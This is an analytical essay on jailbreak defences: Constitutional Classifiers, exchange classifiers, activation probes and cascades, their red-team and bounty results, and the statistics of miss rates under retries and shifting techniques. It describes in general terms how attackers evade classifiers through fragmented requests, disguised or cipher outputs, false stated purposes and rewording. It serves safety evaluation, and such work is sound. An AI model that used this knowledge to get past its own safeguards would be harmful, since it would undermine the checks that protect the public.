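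Retraining doesn't solve this problem. If the developer adds only the attackers' 10 requests to the training data, labeled harmful, the classifier may learn to block everyone who uses that wording. If the developer adds all 10,000 requests with correct labels, the best score for the wording is 10/10,000, or 0.001, so the classifier lets everyone through at any reasonable threshold.

The text usually gives some clue about whether a request is legitimate, such as whose software it involves. But attackers can copy the wording that legitimate users favour, so the clues will be weakest where the developer most needs them.

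Training a classifier to better distinguish the purposes of requests has a similar limit. For each harmful subcategory, Astroware's developers also generated harmless requests with the same topic and vocabulary but a different purpose, such as teaching or journalism. This is a sensible way to stop a classifier from reacting to alarming words, but it also teaches the classifier to give weight to the purpose a user states, and users can falsely claim to be teachers.

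### Settling it by identity

If a developer can't distinguish two users by the text of their requests, it needs other information about them. Anthropic takes this view of high-risk dual use, where it says legitimate and harmful cases differ in "who is doing the work, and under what authorization." It already limits Mythos 5 to selected partners.

Sabadin and colleagues make the same point with an example from child safety. An adult stranger grooming a 13-year-old and an older sibling planning a surprise present could send the child the same message, asking to keep their chats secret from their mother. To tell them apart, a moderator would have to know who sent the message and what came before it.

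Verification could help a lot in the code review example. Suppose 9,500 of the 9,990 legitimate users prove who they are, and the developer exempts them from the block. Blocking everyone else still stops all 10 attackers but blocks only 490 legitimate users, so the false positive rate falls from 100% to 4.9%. If one attacker gets hold of a verified account, the block rate drops to 90%.

The drawbacks are considerable, though. The 490 would probably include students and independent researchers, who have no employer to vouch for them. Knowing who someone is also doesn't establish what they're authorized to do, since a qualified tester can target a system whose owner never agreed to a test. Checking authorization would require evidence about each target as well as each user. Sabadin and colleagues add that a system that uses more context analyzes more ordinary private speech. The checks may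 not exist yet, since in June Anthropic couldn't reliably verify even its users' nationality.

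## How much coverage do broader training data and layered classifiers add?

Checking who a user is helps with requests whose wording doesn't reveal their purpose. For other requests, a developer can try to widen coverage by training a classifier on far more varied examples, or adding layers so that one classifier catches what another misses. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are the best-documented attempt at both. Anthropic trained the first version, from 2025, using a written description of a category of harm instead of a collection of reported jailbreaks. It changed the layers in the second version, from January 2026, after testers found two kinds of attack that got past the first.

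### Training on a category of harm

The method starts with a constitution, a list of plain-language rules defining which content is restricted and which is allowed. Sharma and colleagues published one for chemical weapons. Its restricted list covers acquiring, making and delivering the most strictly controlled chemicals. The list of permitted chemistry is much longer and includes school experiments, cooking, batteries and soap. This second list keeps the classifier from refusing everything that mentions a chemical.

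Language models then turn the rules into labelled examples:

1. A model without safety training writes requests across all the categories, followed by harmful and harmless answers to them.
2. Another model filters out any refusals that slipped in.
3. Augmentation changes the form of the examples while keeping their meaning. It uses translation, paraphrase, different system prompts, known jailbreak techniques and combinations of these.
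4. In automated red teaming, a model reads descriptions of known techniques and writes new attacks, some of them very long or spread over several turns.
5. The developers add a pool of ordinary harmless text, so that the classifier also learns what most traffic looks like.

Augmenting the training data makes it harder for the classifier to learn a shortcut. The same harmful subject appears in many forms, and for the prototype the developers also augmented harmless examples, so an odd format no longer indicates that an example is harmful.

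The method also produces variety with little effort. Suppose a constitution has 50 restricted topics and augmentation has 40 transformations (both numbers are invented). That gives 2,000 combinations, or 78,000 if the developer applies two different transformations in a row. Augmentation automatically puts each new topic into all 40 forms. The training data can therefore cover a category of harm by subject, but a technique that nobody thought to list doesn't appear with any topic.

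Sharma and colleagues trained classifiers with different numbers of transformations and held false positives fixed. Classifiers trained with more transformations generally caught more attacks. More data and larger classifiers also helped, and larger input classifiers lost less accuracy on held-out attacks. The researchers warn, however, that poorly made attack examples can make a classifier worse.

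### What the first version blocked

The headline result is that classifiers raised the share of jailbreak attempts stopped from 14% to 95% in a synthetic test on ten questions about chemical weapons. The researchers built the attempts by combining components from published attacks, attacks on their own prototypes, and text transformations such as ciphers. They dropped attempts that failed even on a model without safety training. Anthropic later reported attack success rates of 86% without classifiers and 4.4% with them.

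This test included 5,681 attempts built from components that were absent from the training augmentation, some of them entirely new, which makes it harder than RapidResponseBench. But a held-out cipher may resemble the ciphers in the training data, and Sharma and colleagues don't give results by technique family. They also chose the classifiers' thresholds to catch as many attacks as possible in their jailbreak dataset, which may slightly inflate the result.

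The output classifier did better on the held-out attacks than on the familiar ones. The researchers offer two explanations. First, although the attacks were new to the input classifier, the answers they produced may have closely resembled those in the output classifier's training data. Second, the new attacks seemed more likely to damage the model's answers, and damaged answers may look more suspicious.

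An output classifier can also flag a harmful answer too late, because the user reads the answer as the model writes it. The researchers cut each blocked answer where the classifier would have stopped it, and a language model judged the part before the cut. In 1.17% of the attempts, the user would already have received harmful information.

The human test used a different system, a prototype with classifiers for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic invited 405 people to attack it and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. About 183 took an active part, spending an estimated 4,720 hours in total (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417). They submitted 113 reports, none of which contained answers to all ten target questions with at least half the detail of an unrestricted model's answers. Nine reports contained more than six answers at that level. No report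 contained more than five answers that matched the unrestricted model's detail.

The most successful reports mainly exploited the grading, either by rewording questions until they looked innocent or by getting the model to write very long answers that earned points through length. The choice of questions also mattered a great deal, since over 30 reports got an answer to the easiest question and only four to the hardest.

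These results are strong, but they come from two different systems. The paid attackers spent thousands of hours on a prototype that refused about 44% of ordinary traffic. The version that was practical to deploy passed an automated test, but those attackers never had a chance to adapt to it. Anthropic later said a bug bounty programme had found one universal jailbreak of the first-generation classifiers. The 2025 paper reports no universal jailbreaks, so this one presumably came from another round of testing.

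### The two classes it missed

Cunningham and colleagues kept testing the first design and found two classes of attack that could evade it: fragmented requests and disguised outputs. A fragmented request spreads a harmful question across pieces of text that each look innocent. A disguised output hides its subject, sometimes so well that only someone who has read the request can tell what the output is about.

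Both attacks work because one classifier in the first system read only the prompt and the other read only the answer. More training examples would not have let either classifier see the other half of the conversation. Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic trained the input classifier to block prompts that tried to set up a code for the answer, because they knew the output classifier might not be able to decode the answer. Attackers got past the input classifier anyway, so including a type of attack in the training data did not guarantee that the classifier would stop every version of it.

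The remedy was the exchange classifier, which scores the prompt and then keeps scoring the answer as the model writes it, a batch of tokens at a time, with the whole conversation as context. Cunningham and colleagues took the kind of classifier they already used on prompts and ran it on the full exchange, without training it specially for this.

The gain therefore came from letting the classifier read the model's answer as well as the prompt. The researchers found that fragmented requests often became detectable once the model started to answer, because it tended to reassemble the pieces in ways that resembled ciphers. The classifier was trained on ciphers, so it could recognize the attack in the answer even when the prompt was unfamiliar.

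Paid attackers found high-risk vulnerabilities about half as often in the exchange classifier as in the older design. Some of that improvement may be due to model size, because the exchange classifier also used a larger language model to check answers than the old output classifier did. The larger model made the new system about 50% more expensive.

### Cutting the cost

To save money, the researchers built a cascade in which a smaller classifier screened all traffic and passed about 10% of it to the main classifier. The smaller classifier cost about a third as much to run on the same traffic. If running the main classifier on everything costs 100 units, the cascade costs about 43, with 33 for the first stage and 10 for the second. The first stage therefore accounts for about 77% of the total, the share Cunningham and colleagues report.

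Most of the remaining computation was in the stage that read everything, so the researchers replaced that stage with an activation probe. They estimate that a probe on Google's 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a separate 4-billion-parameter classifier needs about 8 billion, roughly 21,000 times as many.

A probe that scores every token is hard to train because the labels apply to whole exchanges. If two conversations open with the same harmless paragraph and only one later turns harmful, ordinary training would push the scores for that paragraph towards 0.5.

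Cunningham and colleagues made two changes. They averaged the probe's raw score (the total before the sigmoid function) over the last 16 tokens, so that one odd word couldn't trigger a block. They also gave the error at each position t a weight that depends on this average, z̄:

w_t = exp(z̄_t) / Σ exp(z̄_k)

The sum runs over all positions k in the exchange. If the averages at three positions are −4, −4 and 3, the third gets 99.8% of the weight. So in a harmful exchange, training concentrates on the passage that looks harmful and gives little weight to the harmless opening. In a harmless exchange, any confident false alarm gets nearly all the weight, so training strongly discourages it. This suits a system that ends the answer after one alarm. Both changes lowered the attack success rate, and combining them lowered it most.

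In the final system, the probe passes on about 5.5% of traffic. The verdict on those exchanges combines its raw score with that of a separate classifier:

z = 0.55 × z_probe + 0.45 × z_classifier

A confident verdict from one can therefore outweigh mild doubt from the other.

### Four systems compared

Cunningham and colleagues paid people to attack all four designs. They counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of eight target questions, each with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answer. Cost is the computing cost of the classifiers relative to the first design:

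| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attack queries | Vulnerabilities per 1,000 queries | Refusals on real traffic | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 0.0187 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.0089 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two-stage cascade | 5 | 569,000 | 0.0088 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Probe and classifier combined | 1 | 198,000 | 0.0051 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

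The clearest result is the drop in compute overhead. Anthropic puts the final system's overhead at roughly 1% of the compute used to run Claude Opus 4, compared with 23.7% for the classifiers in the 2025 paper.

The refusal rate fell less than Anthropic's announcement suggests. The announced 87% drop compares the final system's 0.05% with the 0.38% in the 2025 paper. But the researchers' rebuilt version of the first design refused only 0.073% of traffic, and compared with that, the drop is about a third. The final system also refused more traffic than the two systems before it.

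The robustness column measures how often a search turned up a reusable attack, so it can't be read as a miss rate. The counts are also so small that one more reusable attack would have made the final system look worse than the two before it. Anthropic also changed the conditions for the last two systems by raising the top reward from $25,000 to $35,000, replacing four of the eight questions, and giving attackers sample questions with the grading criteria. Most of these changes should have helped the attackers, which makes the low counts more impressive, but the new questions may have been harder to get answers to.

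The number of universal jailbreaks fell too. Attackers found four that got answers to all eight questions from the first design, after 27 hours on average. They found one against the exchange classifier after 100 hours, and none against the last two systems, despite spending an estimated 1,736 hours on the final one.

The bounty programme found no universal jailbreaks of the two-stage cascade, but a footnote in the paper reports that expert attackers outside the programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools. Whether such jailbreaks are found therefore depends on who is searching. The paper reports no comparable expert attempt, successful or failed, against the final system.

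### When do extra layers help?

Suppose that two classifiers each miss 5% of attacks and that either can block a request. If their misses are independent, both miss only 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25%. If they miss exactly the same attacks, the second adds nothing and the pair still misses 5%. For cases in between, let m₁ and m₂ be the miss rates and r the correlation between the misses. Then

P(both miss) = m₁m₂ + r√(m₁(1 − m₁)m₂(1 − m₂))

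If two classifiers each miss 5% of attacks, both miss 0.25% + r × 4.75% of them, where r is the correlation between their misses. A correlation of 0.1 nearly triples the joint miss rate, from 0.25% to 0.73%, and a correlation of 0.3 raises it to 1.7%.

Technique families are an obvious source of correlation between classifiers' misses. Suppose 95% of attacks come from families in the training data, and each classifier misses 1% of them. The other 5% come from an unfamiliar family, and each classifier misses 81% of those. Each classifier then misses 5% of attacks overall. Even if the misses are independent within each group, both classifiers miss 66% of the unfamiliar attacks and 3.3% of all attacks, about 13 times the 0.25% that multiplying their overall miss rates would give. An attacker who sends only unfamiliar attacks gets past both classifiers 66% of the time.

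Adding classifiers does reduce successful attacks. Sharma and colleagues ran a random tenth of the prompts from their human test against different setups. The attack success rate was 14% with safety training alone, 2% with an input classifier added, and 0.5% with an output classifier as well. The output classifier stopped three quarters of the attacks that got past both safety training and the input classifier. The researchers don't report results for the output classifier without the input classifier, so we can't tell how much the two classifiers' errors overlapped.

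Cunningham and colleagues measured the overlap more directly by ranking jailbreak attempts by each classifier's score and comparing the rankings. Two separate classifiers ranked the attempts more similarly than the probe and a separate classifier did. Combining the probe with the small separate classifier also cut attack success more than combining the two separate classifiers, even though running the two separate classifiers took more compute.

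This is decent evidence that different kinds of classifier make different mistakes. The probe and the separate classifiers had essentially the same training data, so the difference probably arises because the probe uses the guarded model's activations while the others use text. The probe was even trained to reproduce the scores of another text classifier, which should make its errors more like theirs.

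The comparison is weaker evidence about unfamiliar techniques. It used about 7,000 exchanges from people whose attacks had never gone into the training data, but it didn't hold out technique families, and two people can easily use the same published technique. The probe alone had an attack success rate of about 1.4% on this set, and that rate could be much higher on a family that none of the attackers tried. Agreement between rankings over thousands of attempts is also little evidence about the few attacks that score low on both.

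Coverage also depends on how a developer connects the layers. An attack has to get past both classifiers in the example above but only one in a cascade, because the second classifier checks only what the first one flags. If each stage misses 5% of attacks independently, the cascade misses 9.75%. A cascade saves money, but by itself it can't catch more attacks than its second stage would catch alone, so the first stage needs a very low threshold for flagging. Cunningham and colleagues set theirs so that it flagged the vast majority of attacks in their internal collections, which again protects best against the kinds of attack in those collections.

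Layers can also fail together for reasons unrelated to their training. In the 2025 bounty programme, one report at first looked like a universal jailbreak, but the cause was a bug that let users receive up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier had flagged the answer, which would have happened even with a perfect classifier.

Judging each kind of protection separately also made ChatGPT Agent, a system that operates a computer for its user, look safer than it was. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how the US testing centre CAISI found two flaws in the system. The testers first thought that other protections made the flaws useless to an attacker, but they then combined the flaws with an attack on the AI model itself and succeeded about half the time.

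### What an attack costs the attacker

Some attacks that get past the classifiers also make the model's answers worse. Two of them lowered Claude Opus 4's score on GPQA Diamond, a science test, from 74.2% to 32.3% and 49%. The test is multiple choice with four options, so guessing would score 25%. The more damaging attack therefore removed about 85% of the model's advantage over guessing, and the other removed about half.

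Cunningham and colleagues were more worried by the gap between the two attacks than reassured by the losses in the model's ability. If one attack can preserve so much more of that ability than another of the same general type, a patient attacker can probably find one that preserves even more. Neither attack used the most elaborate kind of disguise, which only makes sense alongside the request, so the figures don't measure how much ability the model would lose with that kind.

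Sharma and colleagues give a simple model of why even partial damage could matter. Imagine a project with 50 steps, all of which must succeed. With full help from an unguarded model, a novice gets each step right 95% of the time. With a half-detailed answer, the chance is 50%. The researchers assume that an attacker facing the classifiers gets a full answer 60% of the time and a half-detailed one otherwise, based on the best result in their human test. The average chance per step is then

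0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.77

The probability that all 50 steps succeed is 0.95⁵⁰, or 7.7%, in the first case and 0.77⁵⁰, or about 2 in a million, in the second, a reduction of about 36,000 times. The paper reports a larger median reduction, about 100,000 times, because it simulates individual attackers instead of averaging.

The size of this effect depends heavily on the assumption that the attacker gets only one try at each step. If the attacker can tell when a step has failed and can make three independent attempts at each, the chance of success is 99% without classifiers and 54% with them. The classifiers then reduce the chance of success by a factor of less than two, rather than tens of thousands. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that real novices could recover from some errors, and they offer the model only as an illustration. An attacker's ability to recognise a bad answer seems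 to matter at least as much as how often the classifiers let a good one through.

### What outside testers have found

Independent test results are less reassuring than developers' own, though they also show improvement. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) attacks leading models in cooperation with the companies that make them. In its December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report*, AISI said it had found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested. The jailbroken models' answers were about as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards, so jailbreaks don't always cause the loss of ability that Cunningham and colleagues measured.

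The effort needed to jailbreak a system has grown a lot in some cases. AISI tested two unnamed systems, released six months apart, on requests about biological misuse. An expert needed 10 minutes to break the first, using a publicly known weakness. The second took over 7 hours and required a new attack. AISI attributes the increase to extra layers of protection, including Constitutional Classifiers, along with better safety training and faster repair of known jailbreaks.

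Seven hours is far less than the roughly 1,700 hours that bounty hunters spent on Anthropic's final system without finding a universal jailbreak. The figures aren't directly comparable, because AISI doesn't say which system it tested, and its specialists have far more practice than most bounty hunters. AISI expects that a novice would need much longer. A month after Anthropic published its new design, AISI announced an automated attack technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

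Progress has also been uneven. AISI found jailbreaks much more easily outside biology, and some models answered certain harmful requests without any jailbreak. More capable models weren't reliably harder to attack. In data from a public competition, capability explained only about 10% of the variation in robustness. AISI concludes that the effort a developer puts into its defences matters most. The gap between biology and other subjects fits this conclusion, since a classifier trained on a constitution for biological weapons wouldn't be expected to block requests about anything else.

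More recent tests had similar results. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a New York Times report from May, says that AISI had found major gaps in every leading model it tested, and that its team took about six hours to get hacking advice from OpenAI's newest chatbot.

FAR.AI, a nonprofit that researches AI security, has measured coverage of known techniques more systematically. According to *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), it collected more than 60 publicly documented techniques and combined them into 1,000 random attacks and 500 expert-guided ones against each of four models. An attack counted as universal if it worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in one of the test's risk domains:

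| Model | Universal jailbreaks from random search | From expert-guided search | Approximate cost of finding one |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,200 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,200 |

This is the best public evidence that a developer can cover a wide range of known techniques and their combinations. But FAR.AI calls its standard a floor, and developers could have trained against every technique in the test because all of them were public. We therefore can't tell from the zeros how Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol would handle a new family of techniques. The choice of attacks also matters a lot. The expert-guided test used half as many attacks but produced six times as many universal jailbreaks on Grok 4.5 and nearly 13 times as many on Gemini 3.1 Pro.

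### What developers now claim

Both of the models that held up have several layers of safeguards. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a combination of model refusals, classifiers and later review of users' activity. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI added activation classifiers to detect cyber abuse and improved coverage of universal jailbreaks that its automated attackers had found. For the successor, GPT-6 Astra, it put more work into the model's own refusals and into making the safeguards consider several conversations together, which should help when a user splits a request across conversations.

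OpenAI's main figure is that Astra refuses 91.5% of the requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This measures the model, not its classifiers. The share of attacks that the model fails to refuse has fallen from 41% to 8.5%, nearly a factor of five. If the classifiers' misses were independent of the model's, the number of attacks that get past both would fall by the same factor. It would fall less if the attacks that the model still fails to refuse are also the ones that the classifiers miss, and we can't tell from OpenAI's figure whether they are.

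Anthropic's claims for its newer models are mostly about what attackers failed to find, such as a critical-severity jailbreak of Fable 5.1. OpenAI's system card for Astra gives a little more detail about the method. OpenAI reran jailbreaks from earlier rounds of testing to check that they no longer worked, then ran new rounds with its latest automated attackers. The first check covers only techniques that OpenAI already knew about. The second can also cover techniques that OpenAI hasn't trained against, but only those its own attackers can invent.

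## What does a small failure rate amount to at scale?

Even a classifier that stops nearly every attack will let some through if people attack it often enough. The expected number of misses is the number of attempts multiplied by the miss rate, so a 1% miss rate over a million attempts gives an expected 10,000 misses.

We can learn little about the danger from that number alone. It also matters whether attackers retry, which techniques they use, how precisely the developer has measured m, and what an attacker gains from each miss.

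### Counting misses

Miss rates that look almost equal on a test can produce very different numbers of misses. Over a million attempts, a rate of 0.1% gives 1,000 misses and a rate of 0.001% gives 10. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) uses this comparison to argue that developers need much more precise tests of very reliable systems.

N and m must refer to the same set of requests. The million requests above are all attacks, but most requests to a chatbot are harmless. If one request in 100,000 is harmful, a billion requests contain 10,000 harmful ones, and a classifier with a 1% miss rate lets 100 of them through. N also depends on how long a technique works before the developer patches it.

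Some researchers use a failure rate for all queries instead. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that receives a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of producing a harmful output. The expected number of harmful outputs is one a day. The paper also treats this number as the probability of at least one harmful output a day, but that probability is about 63%. About 37% of days would have none, and some would have several.

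The count also depends on how failure is defined. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) projects the number of incidents under three definitions. The strictest counts only harmful answers, the next adds other answers that aren't refusals, and the broadest also adds gibberish. A projection of "10,000 failures" could therefore include many answers that are useless to an attacker.

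### Trying again

An attacker who fails once can try again. If every attempt has the same chance m of getting through and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of k attempts gets through is

1 − (1 − m)^k

With m = 1%, this gives 9.6% after 10 attempts, 63% after 100 and 95% after 300.

Real attempts aren't independent. An input classifier normally gives the same text the same score, so a blocked prompt resent unchanged will normally be blocked again. The guarded model's output is partly random, so the same prompt can get a refusal the first time and an answer the second, which gives an output classifier a new text to score. Rewording the prompt also changes the input classifier's score, but often only slightly, so similar attempts tend to fail together. But an attacker who learns from each block can do better than the formula predicts.

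Requests also differ in how easily they get through. Suppose that attackers want answers to 1,000 harmful requests. The classifier misses 9.1% of attempts on 100 of these requests and 0.1% of attempts on the other 900, so the pooled miss rate is 1%. These are invented numbers, and the attempts on each request are independent:

| Attempts per request | Prediction from the pooled 1% | Weakly guarded requests that get through | Well-guarded requests that get through | All requests that get through |
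| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1% | 9.1% | 0.1% | 1% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 61.5% | 1.0% | 7.0% |
| 100 | 63% | 99.99% | 9.5% | 18.6% |
| 1,000 | 99.996% | nearly 100% | 63% | 67% |

After 100 attempts at each request, the pooled rate predicts that 63% of requests will have got through, but the true figure is 18.6%. Most of the early misses come from the same 100 requests, and repeat misses on a request don't add to the total. For those 100 requests, the pooled rate badly understates the risk. It predicts that 9.6% of them will have got through after ten attempts, but 61.5% have.

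*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) reports this pattern in data from jailbreaks of several leading models on 159 harmful prompts. It tracks the negative logarithm of the success rate, which is close to the failure rate when the success rate is high. For each prompt, this measure fell exponentially with the number of attempts, as the formula implies. For the average success rate, it usually fell much more slowly, following a power law, because a few prompts had a tiny chance of success on each attempt. Llama 3 8B was an exception because every prompt eventually succeeded against it, so no such prompts slowed the fall.

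Testing each request only once can miss harmful answers that appear when the request is repeated. Angell and colleagues sent 313 harmful requests, with no jailbreak, to five small open models trained to refuse such requests. With one answer per request, the share of requests that got a harmful answer ranged from 0.3% to 16.6%, depending on the model. With 10,000 answers per request, the share that got at least one harmful answer ranged from 17.9% to 99.5%. For Llama-3.1-8B, the share rose from 1.6% to 74%.

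These models had no classifiers around them, and few attackers would read 10,000 answers to find a harmful one. The automated judge could also have inflated the results. If a judge mislabels one in 10,000 harmless answers as harmful, 63% of requests will appear to succeed at least once in 10,000 tries, even if the model never gives a harmful answer.

*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) shows that a jailbreak's measured success rate can depend heavily on how the answers are judged. When researchers repeated unchanged requests and checked only for phrases that signal refusal, the apparent success rate was 100%. It was 50% when a language model judged the content of the answers, and about 42% in an informal human review.

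### Forecasting from small tests

Developers can't practically test every request thousands of times, so several groups have tried to predict the results from smaller tests. Estimating each request's success rate from, say, 100 attempts and putting it into the retry formula can miss requests that rarely succeed. If a request has no successes in those attempts, its estimated chance of success is zero for any number of retries. But a request with a true success rate of 0.2% has an 82% chance of no successes in 100 attempts and an 86% chance of at least one in 1,000.

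Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, instead fit a curve, called a beta distribution, to the spread of success rates across requests. Some requests can then have a low rate that the test was too small to reveal. If S(n) is the share of requests that succeed within n attempts, their forecast for a larger number N is

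S(N) ≈ 1 − (1 − S(n)) × (n/N)^α

The exponent α, which comes from the fitted curve, is small when many requests have success rates close to zero. If 60% of requests succeed within 100 attempts and α is 0.3, each tenfold increase in attempts halves the share of requests that have not yet succeeded, so the forecast is 80% for 1,000 attempts and 90% for 10,000. If all the requests were equally vulnerable instead, over 99.9% would succeed within 1,000 attempts.

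The researchers tested this with three attack methods against two models. When they used 100 attempts per request to predict the result of 1,000, their forecast was off by an average of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for the obvious method. One attack method did worse than another on the first attempt but overtook it by the fifteenth. A ranking of attacks or defences can therefore depend on how many attempts the tester allows.

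Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, use a similar curve but run more of their tests on requests that rarely succeed. An attacker with 1,000 tries will almost certainly succeed whether a request works 25% or 75% of the time, so the difference between those rates hardly matters. They warn that extending a power law from early results can mislead because a slower trend may take over later. Their method assumes that each request's success rate stays fixed, so it doesn't cover attackers who adjust their prompts after each failure.

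Angell and colleagues use another method, importance sampling, to reduce the number of samples needed. They alter the model's activations to create an unsafe version that gives harmful answers more often. They then weight each harmful answer by the original model's probability of writing it divided by the unsafe version's. Suppose the unsafe version gives a harmful answer 20% of the time, and the original is 2,000 times less likely to write each of those answers. The original's rate is then 0.2 ÷ 2,000, or 1 in 10,000. Sampling 500 answers from the unsafe version would produce about 100 harmful ones, while 500 from the original would probably produce none.

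In their tests, importance sampling needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than simple counting. It requires access to the model's internals, so most outside testers couldn't use it on a commercial system. The researchers also found that innocent rewording could change a request's risk by several orders of magnitude, so even a very accurate estimate for one wording may be a poor guide to another.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) predict how risky the worst of the many requests a deployed model receives will be. They measure each test request's probability of producing a particular harmful output, transform the probabilities, fit a line to the ten highest, and extend it to larger numbers of requests. In effect, every tenfold increase in the number of requests shrinks the exponent of the highest probability by the same factor. If the riskiest of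 100 requests has a probability of 10⁻⁸ and the riskiest of 1,000 has 10⁻⁶, the exponent has shrunk by a quarter, so the forecast is 10⁻⁴·⁵, or about 1 in 32,000, for the riskiest of 10,000 requests and about 1 in 2,400 for the riskiest of 100,000.

They tested the method on Claude models from 2024 with requests about 19 dangerous substances. When they used 900 requests to forecast the risk for 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Forecasts that accurate help distinguish a remote risk from a likely one, but a developer who expects 10 failures could still see 100. Their tests covered at most a thousandfold increase in scale, while a developer who tests 1,000 requests and expects a billion in deployment would need to extrapolate a millionfold.

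They also assume that the test requests come from the same distribution as the real ones and that attackers don't adapt. Feng and colleagues likewise say that their fitted values describe only the requests and attack methods they tested. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) reports that estimates of a different rare behaviour, extreme use of computing resources, varied substantially with the set of prompts sampled. These methods are good for predicting what more of the same attacks would do, but not what a new technique would do.

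### When attackers change technique

If attackers use technique t for a share q_t of their attempts, and the classifier misses a share m_t of those, the overall miss rate is a weighted average:

overall miss rate = Σ q_t × m_t

Suppose that attackers use two techniques. The classifier blocks 99% of attempts with technique A and 40% of attempts with technique B. These are the misses in a million attempts with different mixes of the two:

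| Mix of attempts | Misses with A | Misses with B | Overall miss rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90% A, 10% B | 9,000 | 60,000 | 6.9% |
| 50% A, 50% B | 5,000 | 300,000 | 30.5% |
| 10% A, 90% B | 1,000 | 540,000 | 54.1% |

The classifier is the same in every row. In the first row, B accounts for a tenth of attempts but 87% of misses. Blocking every A attack that now gets through would lower the overall miss rate from 6.9% to 6%. Raising the block rate on B from 40% to 50% would instead lower it to 5.9%.

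How much attackers switch to B depends on how easily they can learn about it and use it. Some won't know it exists, and others may find that it makes the model's answers worse.

A developer's records can also make the mix look safer than it is. Suppose 100 people use technique A and 100 use B, everyone stops after one success, and attempts are independent. The A users need 100 attempts each on average, or 10,000 in total, and the B users need 1.67 each, or 167 in total. The developer sees about 10,167 attempts and 200 misses, a block rate of 98%, although every attacker succeeded. Retries give the techniques that the classifier blocks well a large share of the recorded attempts. Techniques that work add few attempts to the records, and the developer may not recognise those attempts as attacks.

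### How precise is the measured rate?

A test with no misses doesn't show that the miss rate is zero. If the true rate is m, the chance of seeing no misses in n independent trials is (1 − m)^n. The highest rate that would still produce this result at least 5% of the time is the 95% upper limit:

m = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If a classifier misses none of the attacks in 300 trials, the 95% upper confidence limit on its miss rate is 0.99%. A developer with this result can't rule out 9,900 misses per million attacks of the kind it tested. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below one in a million would take about three million trials without a miss.

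*Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) reports that 2,000 trials per model typically found no failures of the kind it studied. Finding none only puts an upper limit of 0.15% on the failure rate, so two models could both pass the test even if one fails a hundred times as often as the other. The paper's method, which resembles importance sampling, measures failures in an altered model where they are common and uses the result to estimate the rate in the original.

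The 3/n rule also assumes the trials are independent. A thousand variants written from one template may behave almost like a single trial, because the classifier tends to catch or miss them together. *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* (2025) notes that even a model's repeated answers to one prompt aren't always independent. When trials are dependent, the true upper limit on the failure rate can be much higher than 3/n.

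Small counts are uncertain too. In the paid attacks on Anthropic's four classifier systems, Cunningham and colleagues counted between 1 and 13 high-risk vulnerabilities per system. If such discoveries are rare and independent, their number follows a Poisson distribution. For a count of 13, the exact 95% interval for the expected number is 6.9 to 22.2, and for a count of 2 it is 0.24 to 7.2. Dividing by the number of queries gives these rates:

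| System | Vulnerabilities | Queries | Per million queries | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 | 10.0 to 32.0 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 8.8 | 1.1 to 32.0 |
| Two-stage cascade | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 | 2.9 to 20.5 |
| Probe and classifier combined | 1 | 198,000 | 5.1 | 0.1 to 28.1 |

All four intervals overlap, but rates with overlapping intervals can still differ, so it helps to compare them directly. If the first two systems were equally robust, about a quarter of their 15 vulnerabilities should come from the exchange classifier, because it received about a quarter of the queries. It would have two or fewer about 25% of the time by chance. The same calculation for the first and last systems gives 15%.

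The evidence is stronger if we group the three newer systems, which together had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries. If they were no more robust than the first system, a split at least this favourable to them would occur about 4.5% of the time. So the newer designs are probably better, but we can't rank them against each other from these counts. The 4.5% figure is likely too low, because one person may send thousands of queries while working on a single idea, and the test conditions also changed between systems.

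None of these intervals covers attacks that the testers didn't try. Suppose that a share u of future attacks use unknown techniques. The overall miss rate will be

(1 − u) × m_known + u × m_unknown

Testing on known attacks can measure m_known, the miss rate on those attacks, as precisely as the developer's budget allows. But m_unknown, the miss rate on attacks that use unknown techniques, could still be anywhere from 0 to 100%. If m_known is exactly 1% and u, the share of attacks that use unknown techniques, is 5%, the overall miss rate could be anywhere from 0.95% to 5.95%. Running ten times as many tests of known attacks wouldn't narrow that range. Attackers also determine u, and if they all switch to unknown techniques, the overall miss rate could be anywhere from 0 to 100%.

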